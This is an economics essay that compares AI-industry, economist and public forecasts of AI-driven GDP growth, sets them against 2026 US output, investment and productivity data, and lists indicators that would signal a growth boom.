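In their September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas collected several predictions from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond" in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. According to Imas, Musk has also predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, so his forecast will be the first of these that anyone can check.

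Amodei and Aschenbrenner both say "could", so years of ordinary growth would not strictly prove either wrong. Amodei's range, as Moll and Imas report it, also has no dates. Moll and Imas read Douglas's remark as a doubling every year, or 100 percent annual growth, but the words they quote could also mean two doublings over the whole decade, which would require only 15 percent a year (own calculation).

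Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting the answer to a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent would make the economy 4.2 times as large in 15 years, and growth of 30 percent would make it 51 times as large (own calculation). Their baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent, which they call massive, though they say it isn't a forecast.

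The exercise helps catch careless predictions. But it probably lowers people's answers partly because most people underestimate compounding, so a lower answer is not necessarily better. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy. Economists may make the opposite mistake by extrapolating from the past.

### Predictions from economists and the public

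In its survey *AI and Growth* (2025), the Clark Center asked panels of prominent American and European economists whether AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46 percent of the American panel agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European panel gave nearly the same answers. The question didn't define "substantial", so an economist could agree whether they expected AI to add half a percentage point to growth or ten points. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth.

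*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast average GDP growth over two five-year periods, first based on their own expectations and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no more than the cost of human labor, and robots can help in any home or factory.

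| Median forecast of yearly GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

*Source: Karger and colleagues.*

Even the economists' 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compare it with. Some respondents forecast rates well above 10 percent, but no group's median comes near 10 percent, not even the AI professionals'. Assuming rapid progress, the median AI professional saw a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3 percent. The predictions of company leaders therefore seem unusual even within their field, though the 52 AI professionals willing to spend about eight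 hours on the survey may not be typical of it.

Five-year averages also hide a late boom. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15.4 percent in 2029 but averages only about 8 percent a year over the five years to January 2030 (own calculation).

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about eight cognitive tasks. They asked when AI would be able to do each task, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to their "substantial" scenario, in which GDP in 2030 is 8 percent higher than without AI and white-collar employment is 4 percent lower.

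That GDP gain implies average growth of about 3.6 percent over five years (own calculation), well above the 2.4 percent that members of the public forecast in Karger and colleagues' survey. The samples, dates and questions all differ. People who expect capable, widely used AI may not work out what it would mean for GDP, especially when a survey shows them a chart of past growth, as Karger and colleagues' did. They acknowledge that the chart may have anchored the answers.

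The table below puts these forecasts on a common scale. It includes two from Cunningham's compendium that show how easily levels and rates get mixed up. Goldman Sachs forecast that global GDP would rise by a total of 7 percent over ten years. It also forecast an extra 1.5 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in the United States, which adds up to about 15 percent over ten years. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumed the same 1.5 points but let investment respond, and found GDP almost 30 percent higher after a decade.

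| Forecaster | Forecast | Period | Level or rate | GDP after ten years, relative to no-AI path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more | Decade from 2024 | Rate | 11 times |
| Douglas | "Doublings" | 2030s | Level | 3.3 times, if two doublings |
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | Not given | Rate | 2.1–3.3 times |
| Musk | 10% a year or more | Starting within 12–18 months | Rate | At least 2.1 times |
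| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | Next 10–15 years | Rate | 1.2–1.3 times |
| BIS | GDP up almost 30% | Ten years | Level | 1.3 times |
| Goldman Sachs | US productivity up 15% | Ten years after wide adoption | Level | 1.15 times |
| Economists, rapid AI | 3.3% a year | 2025–2029 | Average rate | 1.14 times |
| US adults, through the model | GDP up 8% | By 2030 | Level | 1.08 times by 2030 |
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 2025–2029 | Average rate | 1.05 times |

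*Last column: own calculation, assuming that each rate lasts ten years and that the no-AI path grows at 2 percent.*

Headlines can also confuse readers by adding up several years of output. AI Frontiers puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That is roughly the difference in total US output over ten years between 30 and 2 percent annual growth, since even at 30 percent growth, US GDP in 2035 alone would be about $340 trillion (own calculations).

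### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Cunningham thinks this range exists mainly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. He thinks they disagree much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human work.

Korinek has published very different growth forecasts because he made different assumptions about what AI would be able to do. In 2023, he and two coauthors forecast an 18 percent gain in productivity over ten years, plus an extra percentage point of yearly growth. A year later, he and Donghyun Suh forecast growth of 18 percent a year, assuming that AI would be able to do all human work within 20 years.

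Karger and colleagues tested the claim on economists instead of models and found the opposite. They had each economist's range of growth forecasts, overall and for the rapid scenario, and the probability the economist gave that scenario. This let them divide the total variation in the 2025–2029 forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variation | About how fast AI improves | About growth, given AI's progress |
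|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 4.9% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists | 0.3% | 16.1% |

*Source: Karger and colleagues.*

Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about how AI would affect growth rather than how fast AI will improve. Those who consider rapid progress more likely forecast only slightly higher growth. In February 2026, a related panel gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

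The test has some weaknesses. It combines slow and moderate progress into one category, so economists who disagree about which of the two is more likely appear to disagree about economics. This probably accounts for only about a tenth of the measured disagreement (own calculation from the spread of probabilities and the difference in growth). Respondents may also have pictured the rapid scenario in different ways. Many assumed robots would lag behind cognitive AI, even though the scenario included both. And a test among economists can't fully explain why they disagree with Amodei.

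As a rough comparison, moving from slow to rapid AI progress raises the median economist's growth forecast from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. That is still 6.7 points short of 10 percent, even though AI in the rapid scenario already outperforms people at most tasks. Unless company leaders expect AI far more capable than that, most of the gap between their forecasts and the economist's must come from different views of how AI affects growth.

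Adoption looks like the main point of dispute. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030, up from 3.35 percent in 2024. With today's saving per task, the formula for the TFP gain gives:

0.6 × (0.242 − 0.034) × 0.35 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percent

Over five years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points a year (own calculation). This is close to the economists' forecast that TFP growth would rise from about 1 percent to 2 percent in that scenario, so their numbers are consistent with one another. But AI that outperformed people at most tasks should save far more than today's AI. At the extreme scenario's saving of 0.8, the same adoption would add about 2 points a year, and more once capital had adjusted. The economists' forecast therefore looks low for the AI they were asked to imagine, though double-digit growth would still need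 much faster adoption than they expect.

Cunningham seems to be right about published models, whose results depend heavily on what they assume about AI, but wrong about the people surveyed, who would still disagree about growth even if they agreed about AI.

### GDP and AI investment in 2026

The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the newest official estimate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely. In 2025, growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter, 4 percent in the second and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was at most about 2.5 percent (own calculation), which is close to normal.

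Private demand was stronger. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports that final sales to private domestic purchasers, which cover consumer spending and private investment, rose at a rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter. But this measure includes spending on imports, so it shows how much Americans bought rather than produced. In a running estimate, the Atlanta Fed puts growth in both this measure and GDP at 2.9 percent for the next quarter.

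AI investment is easy to see in the detailed growth figures. In the government's first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that this was partly offset by a surge in computer chip imports and a fall in home building, which data centers crowded out.

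These growth rates cover particular kinds of investment, so they don't measure how much AI added to GDP. The capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft allows a rough estimate. Their annualized third-quarter spending was about 1.2 percent of US GDP higher than a year earlier. If half of that increase went to imports or was spent abroad, AI investment added about 0.6 percentage points to growth over the year, perhaps a quarter of the total (own calculations).

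Investment adds directly to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies' spending rose from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027, the increase would again equal about 0.8 percent of GDP. If spending then stayed at $1 trillion, it would add nothing to growth in 2028 except through whatever the new data centers helped the economy produce (own calculation).

### Productivity

So far, productivity figures show little of that extra output. Karger and colleagues give five-year averages up to 2025 of 2.4 percent for GDP growth, 1.9 percent for labor productivity growth and 1.0 percent for TFP growth. TFP growth is also 1.0 percent on Korinek and colleagues' no-AI path. By contrast, computers added about 0.65 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the late 1990s, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite.

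In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey notes that labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. A San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how intensively workers and machines are used rose 0.2 percent over the year. Neither figure suggests a boom, though they cover different periods, so the gap between them is not all due to the adjustment.

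Frey blames the time people spend checking AI's work. He cites a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own software took 19 percent longer with AI, largely because they had to write instructions, wait for results and correct them. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are much weaker than today's, but his argument should still apply where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, such as in legal filings.

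By mid-2026, AI was estimated to add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP, an amount that would be very hard to detect in these figures. Official figures may also understate AI's gains at first and overstate them later, as Chad Syverson, one of the Clark Center's panelists, expects. Low measured productivity growth today is therefore weak evidence against a boom, though it is not evidence for one.

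### Jobs that AI can do

Evidence on employment in the jobs most exposed to AI is mixed. Karger and colleagues summarize a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations, relative to other work. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but the fall was not linked to firms' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused it. A Dallas Fed study found that employment in highly exposed industries had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found little change in the overall mix of occupations.

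In the extreme scenario, the United States has 21.5 percent fewer white-collar jobs by 2030 than it would without AI. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues don't expect losses that large. They forecast fewer jobs for clerks but expect business and analytical occupations to grow from 20.4 percent of the labor force in 2025 to 21 percent in 2030. Even with rapid AI progress, they expect that share to stay at 20 to 21 percent. These occupations are a narrower group than white-collar work as defined here.

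### Why normal growth fits both paths

Korinek and colleagues say the muted data could mean either that AI's effects will stay modest or that an extreme change is just beginning. GDP figures up to September 2026 can't show which is right, because all three of the paper's scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026. Even in January 2027, GDP in the extreme scenario is only about 2 percent higher than in the modest one (own calculation from the paper's equations). Growth has changed by more than that from one quarter to the next.

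The paths separate quickly after that. Suppose AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in 2026 and its contribution triples every year:

| Year | AI's contribution to growth | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.2 points | 2.2% |
| 2027 | 0.6 points | 2.6% |
| 2028 | 1.8 points | 3.8% |
| 2029 | 5.4 points | 7.4% |
| 2030 | 16.2 points | 18.2% |

*Own calculation, with 2 percent growth from other sources.*

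For the first two years, this economy looks almost the same as one where AI adds 0.2 points every year. Growth then reaches double digits only a year or two after it becomes clearly unusual. But the later rows of the table hold only if the tripling continues. Early data can't show when it will stop, because a contribution that tripled twice and then leveled off would produce the same first three rows.

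Normal growth today therefore barely changes the relative odds of the modest and extreme scenarios. It counts against forecasts of an earlier and larger boom, such as the GATE model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027. A forecaster who keeps predicting a boom in two years should also lose credibility as the years pass without one. The extreme scenario has growth of about 7 percent in 2027, before subtracting the cost of job search, so the GDP figures published in early 2028 will be a fair test of it.

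### Signs to watch

The table compares recent data with the values that 10 percent growth would imply. Most of the implied values come from calculations in earlier sections.

| Sign | Recent value | Value that 10% growth implies |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of all work | 1.4% (mid-2026) | 7.5% by January 2028 and 30% by January 2030, on the extreme path |
| TFP growth | 1.0% a year (average to 2025) | About 6% a year |
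| Labor productivity growth | 1.9% a year (average to 2025) | Nearly 10% a year |
| Investment as a share of GDP | About 25% | 53%, or 38% if capital becomes more productive |
| Labor share of income | 55.5% (2025) | A fall of about 4 points a year, on the extreme path |
| Real yield on 30-year government bonds | 2.7% (May 2026) | 5–8%, if investors are certain |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% (average 1950–2023) | 6.65%, at a σ of 0.3 |
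| New robots each year | 50,000 from China (2026 forecast) | 1.4–4 million for the United States alone |

*Own calculations. The 25 percent for investment is what the investment formula gives for 2 percent growth.*

**AI's share of work** should be the first indicator to change. Forecasters need to estimate it from surveys of hours and tasks rather than from the number of firms that use any AI.

**TFP growth** is the best single sign of a boom because it separates the benefits of using AI from the spending on building it. The required TFP growth rate falls from 6 percent to about 4.4 percent if the labor share drops to 45 percent (own calculation), still more than four times the recent average. Two years above 4 percent would be hard to explain without a boom, though one quarter of fast growth would be weak evidence. TFP growth becomes a less useful sign once machines can do nearly everything,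 since growth could then come mostly from building more of them.

**The investment share** has to rise for fast growth to last, but it would also rise in a bubble. If it climbed well above 25 percent while TFP growth stayed at 1 percent for several years, a bubble would be the more likely explanation. The share matters more than growth in any one category of investment, such as the 37.4 percent growth in information processing equipment.

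The labor share can be a misleading sign of rapid growth. The median economist expects it to fall to 50 percent by 2050 even with GDP growth of only 2.5 percent, and it could stay constant during a long boom if automation and machine productivity rose in step. A fall of 4 points in a single year would be informative, but only if measured within one data series. Korinek and colleagues start from 60 percent and Karger and colleagues from 55.5 percent, a difference unrelated to AI.

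Real interest rates are the weakest sign of a boom, because they could stay low during one or rise for unrelated reasons, such as government debt. A jump in long-term real yields to 5 percent would still show a major change in investors' expectations.

**Physical automation** matters most for judging whether fast growth would persist, because the other signs could all appear during a boom that came only from automating office work. The number of jobs' worth of work that robots do profitably is a better measure than the number of robots shipped. If AI were doing 7.5 percent of all work by January 2028 but robots were still mostly in trials, the United States might be heading for several years of double-digit growth, but there would be little reason yet to expect 20 percent growth.
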